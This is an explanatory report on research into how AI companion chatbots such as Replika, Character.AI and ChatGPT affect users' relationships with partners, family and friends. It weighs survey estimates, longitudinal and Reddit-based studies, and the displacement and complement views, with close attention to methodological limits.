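# How AI companions affect their users' relationships with partners, family and friends

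## AI companions, their users, and what counts as an effect on a relationship

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, emotional support or romance. Some companies build chatbots for that purpose. Replika, an app that dates from 2017, lets users choose the chatbot's name, its avatar and whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and Character.AI lets them design characters to talk to. Other people end up talking about their day, their worries or their marriage with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets mainly for practical tasks. That chatbot is then a companion too, because the term depends on how someone uses it. A romantic companion plays a boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse.

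Dedicated companion apps have had many users for years. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024. By 2023 about 40% of its users described their Replika as a romantic partner or spouse, a figure given in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of a Chinese-language community of people in romances with AI. The user totals include people who signed up once and left, so they are a poor guide to how many people have a companion now.

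Many users of AI companions also have a husband or wife, parents, children and friends. Researchers and therapists disagree about how companions affect those relationships, and much of the disagreement comes from looking at different users and measuring different outcomes.

### From assistant to confidant

Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 heavy users each of ChatGPT and Replika, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week and for at least a month, and then interviewed 15 from each group. Respondents ranked sixteen roles that the chatbot might play for them. On average, ChatGPT users put "assistant" first and "partner" last, while Replika users put "friend" first, as the marketing would suggest. But "advisor" came third for ChatGPT users and second for Replika users, and Replika users ranked "assistant" and "partner" equally.

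The two groups of users had similar personalities and, on most measures, similar mental health. Replika users reported more depression and loneliness, but the difference in loneliness was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

In the interviews, 13 of the 15 ChatGPT users described it as a productivity tool, but about a third of the group had also started using it as a confidant or counsellor. A 23-year-old man began confiding in it after moving to a city where he felt isolated. A 37-year-old father first asked it medical questions about his son's chronic illness and later turned to it for emotional support. Of the 15 Replika users, 14 used the app mainly for company, and about half of them also used it for practical help, such as with writing or a foreign language. One woman had two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted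 the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

A 52-year-old man who had tried Replika out of loneliness after separating from his wife told the interviewers, "She's like a person but better." He called himself married to it. He also said that walking in the park with her on his phone was not the same as holding hands with someone, and nearly all the Replika users said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed. These were volunteers who used their chatbots a great deal, so their accounts show how such a bond can feel and start, but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

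Unintentional beginnings also outnumber deliberate ones in a larger collection of posts. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members, and had a language model classify them. About one post in six explained how the relationship had begun. Of all posts, 10.2% described starting it unintentionally, most often through work or other practical tasks, and 6.5% described looking for it. ChatGPT came up in 36.7% of posts and Replika in 1.6%.

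The direction is much more believable than the ratio. Replika users have their own Reddit forum, which must account for some of the gap between the two products. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI also have a reason to stress that they weren't looking for an AI companion, because it helps them rebut the idea that they are lonely or desperate, as they often do when introducing themselves. When the researchers repeated the classification with a second language model, the two sets of results agreed only moderately.

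### How many people use companions

Published estimates of how many people in the United States use AI companions differ by a factor of seven or more. Vantage Point Dallas Counseling, a counselling practice in Texas, reported in *Artificial Romance* that 28% of adults have an intimate or romantic relationship with AI. The Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University, found in *Virtual Valentines?* (2025) that nearly one in five adults had chatted with an AI romantic partner. In *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, Lira, Folk and colleagues (2026) reported a figure of 10% from a Gallup survey of young adults. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship.

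| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage Point Dallas Counseling | 1,012 US adults from SurveyMonkey's panel | At least one intimate or romantic relationship with an AI, casual sexual chat included | 28% |
| Wheatley Institute | 3,000 people across the US | Having chatted with an AI romantic partner at any time | Nearly 20% |
| Lira and colleagues | Nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28 | AI as a romantic partner, at least monthly | 10% |
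| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults from a randomly recruited panel | "Ever use" chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same 5,119 adults | "Ever use" chatbots for companionship | 4% |

Much of the spread comes from wording. Vantage Point Dallas Counseling counted a "sexy casual chat" as a relationship, and its respondents reported some kind of relationship with systems including Alexa, the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly and the programming tool GitHub Copilot. A marketing agency's report, cited in Axios' *Gen Z fears (and loves) AI* (2026), puts the share of Gen Z in a "meaningful relationship" with AI at 49%, but that phrase could cover almost anything. A plainer question can produce a much lower number. In an earlier YouGov survey, described in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, 1% of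 adults under 40 said they already had an AI friend. Broad definitions can also hide how few people use chatbots for romance. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of online adults as companion users, including people who merely amuse themselves with a chatbot, but only 9% of that group (about 2.4% of online adults) use it for romantic chat.

Emotional support is a looser category than companionship. The Pew question covers "emotional support or advice", so someone who occasionally asks a chatbot how to word an apology can truthfully answer yes. Confiding is different from both. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 13% of US adults said they had told a chatbot a secret or problem they had not told any person.

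Survey questions also differ in the period they cover. "Have you ever" counts everyone who has tried a romantic chatbot, even for ten minutes, so the share of any given group who answer yes can only rise with time. "In the past month" comes closer to measuring a habit. Gottfried and colleagues' wording, "Do you ever use", falls between the two because it covers present behaviour but sets no minimum. Pew's earlier question about chatbots was "Have you ever used", so even Pew's own trend line combines answers to differently worded questions.

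Wording may also explain why the Gallup and Pew results for young adults are so inconsistent. Gallup finished its survey in October 2025, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 23% of the 18- to 28-year-olds surveyed had used AI as a friend and 10% as a romantic partner. Four months later, only 7% of adults under 30 told Pew that they ever use chatbots for companionship, according to the age breakdown in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Romance is surely a kind of companionship, so Gallup's monthly figure for romance should be lower than Pew's figure for ever seeking companionship. Pew's margin of error for this age group, 4.3 percentage points, might explain the gap between 7% and 10%, but it is too small to explain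 the gap between 7% and 23%. Perhaps someone who jokes with ChatGPT in the evenings would say they use it "as a friend" but not "for companionship", because the second phrase sounds like an admission of loneliness.

Survey estimates also depend on who answers, especially when the behaviour is rare. Commercial survey firms often use opt-in panels of people who signed up online to answer questions, usually for a small reward. These people may well spend more time online than others do, and balancing the sample by age and income does not correct for that. Some also click through without reading. Suppose that 2% of the population has a romantic companion, and that 60 of 1,000 respondents answer at random. About 19 of the 940 careful respondents truthfully say yes, as do about 30 of the 60 careless ones at random. The estimate is then 4.9% instead of 2%, and most of the people counted as users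 are careless respondents. The same 60 people would hardly change an estimate of something that half the population does, because their false yes and no answers would roughly cancel out.

The 28% figure shows signs of this. Vantage Point Dallas Counseling removed answers that looked incomplete or insincere, and it gives a margin of error of about 3 points, but that covers only random sampling error. Among the respondents with a romantic AI tie, more reported a committed relationship with several people at once (11.9%) than a marriage or similar long-term commitment (8.8%), which is hard to believe in a country where about half of adults are married. Each of the eleven relationship statuses drew between 4% and 12%, and random clicking would give each about 9%.

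Pew avoids the worst of these problems by mailing invitations to a random sample of home addresses, so that nobody can volunteer for the panel. But after refusals and dropouts at every stage, the cumulative response rate is 3%. Some users may also hide their use. One man Manoli and colleagues interviewed said his family and friends would think he was crazy if they knew about his Replika. Still, the Pew numbers are the best available for adults. About one in ten Americans gets emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and about one in twenty-five uses one for company. The shares are 20% and 7% among people under 30, and 2% and 1% among those over 65. Romantic use is probably in the low single digits for all adults and higher for the young, perhaps as high as Gallup's 10%.

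The share of users who have a human partner is much harder to estimate. Vantage Point Dallas Counseling puts it at "up to" 53% of people with a romantic AI tie, but respondents could give several answers and the group is the doubtful one just described. In the Reddit study, Pataranutaporn and colleagues placed 72.1% of posts in a category for users who were single or did not mention a partner, but not mentioning a partner in a post about a chatbot is weak evidence of being single. Another 4.1% of posts mentioned a partner who knew about the companion, and 0.7% a partner who did not. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* provides firmer evidence because it starts from people in relationships, though it covers only young adults. It reports that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a romantic companion. Users with partners are evidently not rare, but none of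 these sources supports an estimate of the percentage of users who have one.

### What an effect could be

An AI companion affects a relationship if the relationship goes differently than it would have without the companion. Nobody can observe how it would have gone otherwise, and users' own accounts do not settle the question. A divorced 43-year-old man told Manoli and colleagues that he stopped looking for human dates as soon as he met his Replika. The chatbot may have taken the place of a human partner, but he also believed that romance was no longer realistic for him after the divorce and with a child to raise, so he might have stopped looking anyway.

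Arguments about AI companions also tend to confuse at least five outcomes. Loneliness is the feeling of having less contact than one wants, or poorer contact, so a woman with a husband and a busy office may still be lonely. Social isolation is having little actual contact with people, even if one is content with it, as a widower with two visitors a week may be. Time with people is a separate outcome, because someone can cut the hours spent with friends by a third and still be far from isolated. Relationship quality includes how satisfied the partners are, how well they communicate, and how stable the couple is, meaning how unlikely they are to break up. Researchers usually measure stability by asking one partner about thoughts of leaving. The fifth outcome is harm to the other person, such as a partner's jealousy or a friend's sense of neglect, which a questionnaire for the user will mostly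 miss.

An AI companion's effects can be good by some measures and bad by others, even for the same user. Suppose a woman called Marta has moved to a new city for her husband Tom's job. She is lonely, phones her sister four evenings a week, and quarrels with Tom about the move. She starts talking to ChatGPT at night after Tom falls asleep. Six months later, she feels much less lonely. She phones her sister only once a week, and her sister misses the calls. She and Tom quarrel less because she now takes her complaints to the chatbot, and if a researcher asked, she would report being more satisfied with her marriage. But Tom no longer hears what is troubling her, and he is badly hurt when he comes across a long conversation about whether she should have married him.

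A study of Marta's loneliness would find a benefit, while a study of her phone calls would find a loss. If researchers asked about her marriage, she would describe it more favorably than Tom would. Such mixed results are plausible. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, regular users of romantic companions reported higher satisfaction with their human partners but lower stability in those relationships.

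Asking people directly does not resolve the difficulty. When Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt their relationships with other people, 13% said they help, 15% said they hurt and 72% said neither. Most of those users search for information and never seek company from a chatbot, so the 72% is unsurprising. To answer, they also had to guess what their relationships would be like without chatbots. The general public is more pessimistic about lonely users. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 39% of adults said that chatbots do more to hurt people who turn to them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. Few adults use chatbots for company, so most of these answers are opinions about other people's lives.

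### What each kind of study can show

Most surveys of companion users are cross-sectional, meaning they measure everything at one point in time. If such a survey finds more loneliness among companion users than among other people, there are several possible explanations. The companions may have made users lonely, or users may have turned to companions because they were already lonely. A third factor, such as a divorce or a disability that keeps a person at home, may also have caused both. Statistical adjustment can remove the influence of factors the researchers measured, but it cannot establish whether the loneliness or the companion use came first. These surveys are best used to show how common something is and what tends to go with it.

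A longitudinal study measures the same people at two or more times. If people who use companions heavily in January are lonelier by June, while equally lonely non-users have not changed, the order of events is consistent with an effect of the companion. If instead the loneliest people in January are the ones who have taken up companions by June, loneliness seems to lead to companion use. Both patterns can occur in the same sample. This design cannot rule out that something else in between, such as a break-up in March, raised both chatbot use and loneliness by June without either causing the other.

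In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who uses the companion and who does something else. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them can credibly be attributed to the companion. But researchers can only assign people to chat for a few weeks, not to fall in love with a chatbot or keep one secret from a spouse for two years. The people they recruit may also differ from those who seek out a companion or gradually come to rely on one. An experiment can therefore show no effect of moderate use on volunteers even if heavy use seriously damages some marriages. It can also show harm to people assigned a companion that those who chose one would not suffer.

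Four views recur in the debate, and more than one can be true of the same user. The displacement view is that people give companions time, effort and feeling that they would otherwise have given to other people. The complement view is that companions leave human relationships intact or improve them, by offering support when nobody else is available and by helping users deal with the people in their lives. The selection view is that the people who take up companions were lonely or unhappy in a relationship before they started. The rival view is that a romantic companion competes with a human partner much as another lover would, and can hurt that partner even if the user spends no less time at home.

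## The displacement view: companions take time and effort away from people

Friends and family lose out when someone talks to a chatbot only if that person would otherwise have spent the time with them. Someone who chats with Replika instead of watching television has taken nothing from them. Defenders of the displacement view therefore need to explain why companions would replace people in particular, and they can offer three reasons.

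### How a companion could crowd people out

The simplest reason is that people have limited free time, and most of them have it at the same time of day. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,182 users of Character.AI how long they chatted with its characters each day, and the average answer was roughly half an hour. That need not take time away from anyone, but the longest option on the questionnaire was more than three hours. A person with a job who chats that much has to take most of the time from evenings and weekends, when friends and partners are also free. Time with friends is also easy to cut, because neglecting them doesn't put a person's job at risk.

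A companion could also reduce contact while taking up hardly any time, by relieving the loneliness that drives people to seek each other out. The unpleasantness of loneliness is useful because it gets people to phone a friend or go to a party they would rather skip. A chatbot that eases the feeling at eleven at night also removes a reason to arrange something for Saturday. Yutong Zhang, who led the Character.AI research, calls this kind of comfort a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Marta, the imaginary wife who talks to ChatGPT after her husband has gone to sleep, used to phone her sister in the evenings. Her chats don't take up that time, but she phones less because she has already told the chatbot the complaints she used to phone about.

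The remaining reason is that users may compare their friends with the companion. A companion replies at once, at any hour, on whatever subject the user has chosen, while friends forget things, want to talk about their own week, and may live far away. After several months with the chatbot, users may start to find their friends hard work, even though the friends have not changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could happen as users' expectations of relationships shift. Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on a study of Replika users, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that a companion "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships".

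Of the three, this is the most worrying for people who live with a user. A husband can spend as many hours with his wife as before and still find her less patient with him. Deleting the app would free up her time at once, but her impatience could last longer.

These three effects could reinforce one another. A user who goes out less gets fewer invitations, which leaves more empty evenings and more reason to open the app. Stanford HAI describes a vicious circle like this as a risk for people who already have few friends. The argument is also stronger for companions than it was for older media, because a companion does part of what a friend does. Television took up people's evenings, but viewers still needed friends to talk to about problems at work.

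These arguments are plausible, but they are not evidence. Researchers in the 1990s had data when they made much the same case about the internet.

### The internet paradox

"Internet Paradox", published in 1998 by Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, came out of HomeNet, a project that tracked how going online at home affected 93 families in Pittsburgh (Carnegie Mellon News, 2001). The families were new to the internet in 1995 and 1996. Those who used it more became somewhat less involved with other people and somewhat worse off psychologically. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) described these effects as "small but reliable". The researchers called the result a paradox because the families had used the internet heavily to communicate, and communicating with others is generally good for people.

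Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2002), in *Internet Paradox Revisited*, went back to 208 of the original respondents three years later and found that the negative effects had dissipated, except for stress. They also followed a new sample of 406 people who had just bought a computer or television in 1998 or 1999. In that group, internet use generally went with more communication, more social involvement and better well-being. But introverts and people with little social support did worse the more they used the internet, while extraverts and people with plenty of support did better. The researchers called this a "rich get richer" pattern.

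Other researchers challenged this pessimistic interpretation at about the same time. *In Defense of the Internet* (2002) reported that participants' loneliness and depression fell over the course of a study in which they had five online chat sessions with an anonymous partner. The study had no comparison group that didn't chat, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

Worries about companions may fade in the same way. Kraut's team thought that the families had changed how they used the internet as they gained experience, and companion users may learn too. But the internet also became more sociable for each user as more of that user's friends and relatives went online, and nothing similar happens with a chatbot. A woman's Replika brings her no closer to her brother when he downloads one as well. The episode is a better argument for caution about early results in general than for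 expecting these worries to fade. The 1998 study was careful and followed people over time, but it was still a poor guide to the same people's lives three years later. Nearly all the research on companions is at that early stage.

The "rich get richer" pattern also implies that companions do the most harm to people with the fewest friends, a prediction researchers can test. Kraut co-wrote two studies of Character.AI users that are relevant to it, one lasting a year.

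### A year with Character.AI

The year-long study is the most direct test of displacement so far among people who chose a companion for themselves. Zhang and colleagues recruited US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. The 1,182 people in the first survey had an average age of 30, and 59% were in a romantic relationship. About twelve months later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers counted their engagement as zero.

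The researchers measured engagement in three ways. "Interaction intensity" combined daily chatting time, the number of characters users felt able to confide in, and agreement with statements such as that the chatbots had become part of their daily routine. "Companionship use" recorded whether users turned to the characters for company or described them as companions. "Self-disclosure" recorded how freely users told the characters personal things. Six questions about well-being covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from other people.

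Engagement tended to persist and become more personal. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for how much they had already done so. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. That rise excludes everyone who quit, so it overstates the whole group's shift towards companionship. Still, it fits the accounts of people who first used a chatbot as a tool or a game and later came to confide in it.

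A mediation analysis is the crucial part for the displacement view. It splits the link between engagement and well-being into a part that runs through time spent with people in person and a part that doesn't. The researchers expressed each link as a standardised coefficient, the number of standard deviations by which one quantity differs, on average, when the other is one standard deviation higher. A user one standard deviation above the average for intensity of engagement is more engaged than about five-sixths of the sample.

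Such a user reported 0.17 standard deviations less time with people than the average user. Each standard deviation of time with people, in turn, went with 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the part that runs through in-person time:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The other two measures of engagement give nearly the same answer.

| Engagement at follow-up | Link to in-person time | Link from in-person time to well-being | Product (indirect link) | Remaining direct link to well-being |
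|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

An indirect link of −0.02 is statistically distinguishable from zero but very small. It would move a user from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th. Judging from the figures for the separate questions, well-being in this sample had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference is about 0.03 of a point on a seven-point scale. By comparison, the coefficient linking well-being at the start to well-being a year later was 0.73.

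The true figure could be somewhat larger, because the researchers measured in-person time with a single question, and imprecise answers tend to make links look weaker than they are. But even if half of the variation in those answers were noise, correcting for it would only about double the product, to roughly −0.05. The effect could also be large for a few people even though the average is small, and this analysis would not detect that.

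For anyone mainly interested in relationships, the −0.17 link is more relevant than the well-being result because it directly concerns time with people. The link is modest but not trivial, equivalent to the difference between the middle of the range for in-person time and about the 43rd percentile. If companions caused that difference and millions of people used them intensively, the total time lost would be substantial.

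The study can't establish that companions caused users to spend less time with people. It asked about time with people only in the second survey, so nobody knows whether that time had fallen over the previous year. A man who saw his friends once a month both before and after he started using Character.AI contributes to the −0.17 as much as a man who went from seeing them weekly to monthly. The question also covered classmates and co-workers. Someone who started working from home between the surveys would report far less contact, and might well chat more with a companion, without having neglected any friends.

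The well-being results have a similar weakness, even though the researchers measured well-being twice. Engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later once the analysis included engagement at the end (−0.03, far from statistically significant). Engagement at the time of the second survey was associated with lower well-being. When Zhang and colleagues simulated use between the surveys, the negative link grew weaker the more they relied on use at the start. One would expect this if some people turned to chatbots during a bad year. Folk and Dunn's year-long study in four countries, described in Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, points to influence in both directions.

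Zhang and colleagues also conclude that lower in-person interaction mainly explains the link between engagement and lower well-being, but their figures don't support "mainly". For intensity, the whole link is about −0.08, and only −0.02 of it, between a quarter and a third, runs through in-person time. The remaining −0.06 narrowly misses statistical significance, but that doesn't show it is zero. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the remaining link was −0.11 and statistically significant. So if engagement does lower well-being, it probably does so mostly in some way other than by reducing time with people.

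Finally, 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of this loss is less worrying because 59.5% of the original sample had left Prolific, the platform through which the researchers recruited and paid them. But compared with the dropouts, the people who returned had used Character.AI less intensively at the start, had lower well-being, and were more often single. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it works only as far as the measured differences capture the reasons for dropping out. Heavy users who were doing well seem to have been especially likely to drop out, and their absence would make companions look worse.

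### Users with many friends and users with few

An earlier study by the same team has a larger sample and better information about what users did with their chatbots, though it surveyed everyone only once. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom donated chat histories containing more than 460,000 messages in total. The two studies recruited the same kind of users from the same platform, and their samples probably overlap, so they should not be counted as independent evidence.

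Participants' stated reasons for using Character.AI revealed little about how they used it. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbots. Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the donated chat sessions, and romantic role-play in 68%. Some of that was storytelling, and writing a love scene between two invented characters doesn't necessarily mean the user is in love with either of them.

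People who said they used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, by about half a point on the seven-point scale. The gap was smaller when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions or chats. It was larger among people who used the chatbots intensively and among those who disclosed a lot to them, but only when the researchers used people's stated main purpose.

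Intensive use in general went with higher well-being, the opposite of what the year-long study found. The questionnaire may partly explain this, because one of the statements it used to measure intensity was "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", and cheerful people may be more likely to agree with that. The later study also lost heavy users who were doing well, which may have helped to reverse the result. Because the two findings conflict, neither should be given much weight.

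Users with smaller networks of close friends and family were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose for using chatbots, and they told the chatbots more about themselves. But single users were a little less likely than those with partners to say they used chatbots mainly for companionship.

Network size made no clear difference to how companionship use related to well-being. The gap in well-being between companionship users and others should have been wider among people with few friends if companions did the most harm to isolated people, as the "rich get richer" pattern predicts, and narrower if companions made up for missing friends. Zhang and colleagues found neither, and a statistical comparison favoured the model in which the gap did not depend on network size by about 6.5 to 1. This is not settled, since only about 130 participants had named companionship as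 their main purpose.

 

Network size did make a difference for intensity of use. More intensive use went with higher well-being, most strongly among people with small networks. From the published coefficients, one standard deviation more intensity went with about 0.36 points more well-being for someone whose network was well below average size, and about 0.14 points more for someone whose network was well above it. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign of substitution, because it also means that having many friends went with a smaller advantage in well-being among heavy users than among lighter users. But the same coefficient fits the idea that chatbots help people who have few friends. Stanford HAI reported that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks, but the analysis did not find that.

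The earlier study did not measure time with people, so it bears on displacement only indirectly. It suggests that people who seek company from a chatbot have lower well-being than other users, and that those with few friends are somewhat more likely to seek it. The researchers point out that low well-being may as easily lead to companionship use as result from it.

### What users report about withdrawing

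Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to study change over time. They searched for people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and took each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date. They then compared what 1,984 of these users wrote anywhere on Reddit in the year before that date with what they wrote in the year after. Three comparison groups, each with more than 5,000 people, had posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. The researchers matched the groups on how often they posted, the words they used, and how much distress their earlier posts expressed.

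After the starting date, Replika users' posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, relative to all three groups. For loneliness, the extra increase was about half a percentage point of posts, which is large given how few posts express loneliness. In the later period, Replika users' rate was 63% to 106% higher than that of the matched groups. Replika users also wrote more about relationships.

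This design is better than a single survey because it compares people with their own past and with similar people over the same period. Its serious weakness is that the researchers collected each person's entire Reddit history, which after the starting date includes posts in the Replika forums, where people explain why they downloaded the app, often after a divorce or a death. The software that flagged lonely posts was trained on a forum about loneliness, so it could flag these explanations regardless of how the writer felt that day. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a new topic of conversation rather than more loneliness. The starting date is also the date of a first post, which may come long after someone started using Replika, or just after a break-up that caused both the post and the loneliness. Aalto University called the work one of the first causal studies of its kind, but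 Yuan and colleagues state that it can't establish true causality.

Reddit posts also can't show how often someone has dinner with a friend. The closest measure was the ratio of replies to original posts, which roughly indicates how much a person engages with others on the site. The ratio fell relative to the chatbot and voice-assistant groups but not relative to people who posted about neither. These results are too inconsistent to support much of a conclusion.

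The evidence about withdrawal comes instead from interviews with 18 users of companion apps. A woman in her late teens or early twenties, who was married or had a partner, said she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human company first and had planned to go out, but usually ended up in bed chatting with Replika. Her account fits both the relief and the comparison explanations, because she felt no strong need for people and, when she did want to see them, found it too much effort. Another participant said his family and friends complained about how much he talked to chatbots.

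Some participants also described other people's disapproval as a cause of withdrawal, largely separate from time or comfort. One woman had tried to introduce chatbots to other people, and most of them reacted badly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that users who expect such reactions may reach out to others less. In that case, part of the withdrawal might lessen if companions became more ordinary.

Not everyone in the interviews withdrew. One man, whose conversations with a friend kept petering out, practised on a fictional character that resembled her and said it helped him organise his thoughts. The researchers recruited their interviewees from forums and groups for companion users, so the accounts show that withdrawal happens and what it can feel like, but not how common it is.

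In *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, Xiao (2026) surveyed a larger group of 843 people in China aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion app in the previous three months. They rated how far they agreed with statements about their own withdrawal, for example that frequent chats with AI had led them to arrange fewer meetings with people offline. The average answer was close to the middle of the scale, so a fair number of users apparently believed that companions had taken some of their time with people. Heavier users agreed more strongly and were lonelier, and perceived withdrawal statistically accounted for about a third of the link between companion use and loneliness.

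The link between perceived loss and loneliness was much stronger among people who define themselves through their close relationships. Among those who don't, the path from companion use to loneliness through perceived loss was too weak to distinguish from zero. Losing an evening with friends should hurt more if friends are central to one's life.

But the statements themselves name AI use as the cause. Nobody can agree that they meet people less "because I often chat with AI" without chatting often, so heavy users will tend to score higher even if their social lives have not changed. Xiao acknowledges this. The survey also asked how often participants saw friends or family in person, and the answers suggest how much the problem matters. Companion use had a correlation of 0.44 with the perceived loss of contact, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but only −0.11 with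 how often people reported meeting. Meetings were measured with a single crude question, which would weaken the second correlation somewhat. Even so, companion use was much more closely tied to users' belief that companions had displaced people than to the amount of contact they reported. As in the Character.AI study, everything was measured too late to show whether contact had fallen.

Random assignment would solve that problem, and one team used it, though only with imagined chats. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria asked 167 college students to imagine feeling lonely and turning to a digital friend. Half read about a chatbot that responded with great empathy, and half about one that gave more generic replies. The students then rated how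 they expected to feel afterwards. Those who read about the empathetic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people, and how close they felt to the chatbot seemed to explain the difference. In a second experiment, with 350 students, both expectations grew stronger when participants imagined the chatbot as a figure sitting in their room.

The relief explanation predicts this pattern of better moods and weaker ties. But a student who had never used a companion might guess the same, since the idea that chatbots isolate people is widespread. Despite the headline, the study didn't measure anyone's social ties. Both groups imagined a chatbot, so the experiment compares a warm one with a bland one and can't show how either compares with having none. The team also collected comments from real users, some of whom said they were ignoring their friends because the chatbot's attention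 was easier to get. Those comments are closer to actual behaviour than the students' predictions, but people who post about their chatbots aren't a random sample of users.

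## The complement view: companions add support and help users with people

In early surveys, Replika users more often said that the app had helped their relationships with people than that it had harmed them, and some said it had made them better at talking to others. People who hold the complement view take these reports seriously. They also dispute the displacement argument's assumption that users would otherwise have spent their hours with a companion on other people.

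### What a companion could add

A companion is most obviously useful when nobody else is available, such as in the middle of the night or when the user cannot leave the house. One respondent to Elon University's survey described living "a very isolated life" because of health problems and relying on AI for company. Someone this isolated has little time with friends for a companion to displace. *Chatbots as social companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) suggests that non-users may expect companions to do harm because they have more relationships that a chatbot could crowd out. People who seek out a companion may have fewer relationships, or may lack the social skills to build them.

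Companions also let shy people rehearse conversations. Someone who dreads asking a colleague to lunch can try out the words as often as they like, without embarrassment. Another of Elon's respondents asked a chatbot how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson. This kind of rehearsal probably teaches people what to say better than it teaches them to cope with the answer, because chatbots respond far more patiently than most people do.

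A companion might also take some pressure off a partner. Few husbands want to hear the same complaint about a wife's boss every evening, and a marriage may benefit if she takes it to a chatbot instead. The husband loses little by this, but if her complaint is about him, he loses the chance to explain himself or to change. One woman in the Elon survey wrote that she and her boyfriend often argued about how frequently to have sex. She never raised it with her friends, but she did write about it to ChatGPT, which she said "validates my feelings with reasoning". Her friends lost nothing, since she would not have told them anyway. It is less clear whether her boyfriend is better off, because she gave ChatGPT only her side.

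The most ambitious claim is that confidence gained with a companion carries over to relationships with people. One woman in Guingrich and Graziano's study, who had post-traumatic stress disorder from earlier relationships, wrote that Replika had made her "a better communicator" and given her a safe place to experience trust. She added that she still had very good human friends. This claim needs more evidence than the others because a companion that builds confidence should lead to more or better contact with people, while one that keeps someone company on a sleepless night only has to leave their friendships as they were.

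### Instant messaging as the model

Researchers had already found a similar effect, which they called stimulation, with earlier online communication. For *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, Valkenburg and Peter (2007) surveyed 1,210 Dutch internet users aged 10 to 17 in December 2005, when teenagers talked online mostly by instant messaging. They described the displacement and stimulation hypotheses as sharing one causal chain, in which online communication changes how much time teenagers spend with their existing friends, that time affects the quality of the friendships, and good friendships make teenagers more satisfied with life. The hypotheses differ only on whether online communication reduces time with friends (displacement) or increases it (stimulation).

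Teenagers who used instant messaging more also spent more time with their friends in person, with a standardised coefficient of 0.15. The coefficient for public chatrooms was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Valkenburg and Peter attribute the difference to whom the teenagers were talking to. Of their respondents, 91% said they often or always used messaging to talk to existing friends, compared with 37% for chatrooms, where they were more likely to meet strangers.

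The result is weaker than it is often taken to be. Teenagers who messaged more saw their friends more, and those who saw their friends more rated the friendships more highly, but teenagers who messaged more did not rate their friendships more highly overall (the correlation was −0.01). The positive link through time together (0.15 × 0.32, or about 0.05) was offset by a negative link of about the same size that did not involve time together. The survey was also cross-sectional, and outgoing teenagers may simply do more of everything with their friends, as Valkenburg and Peter acknowledge.

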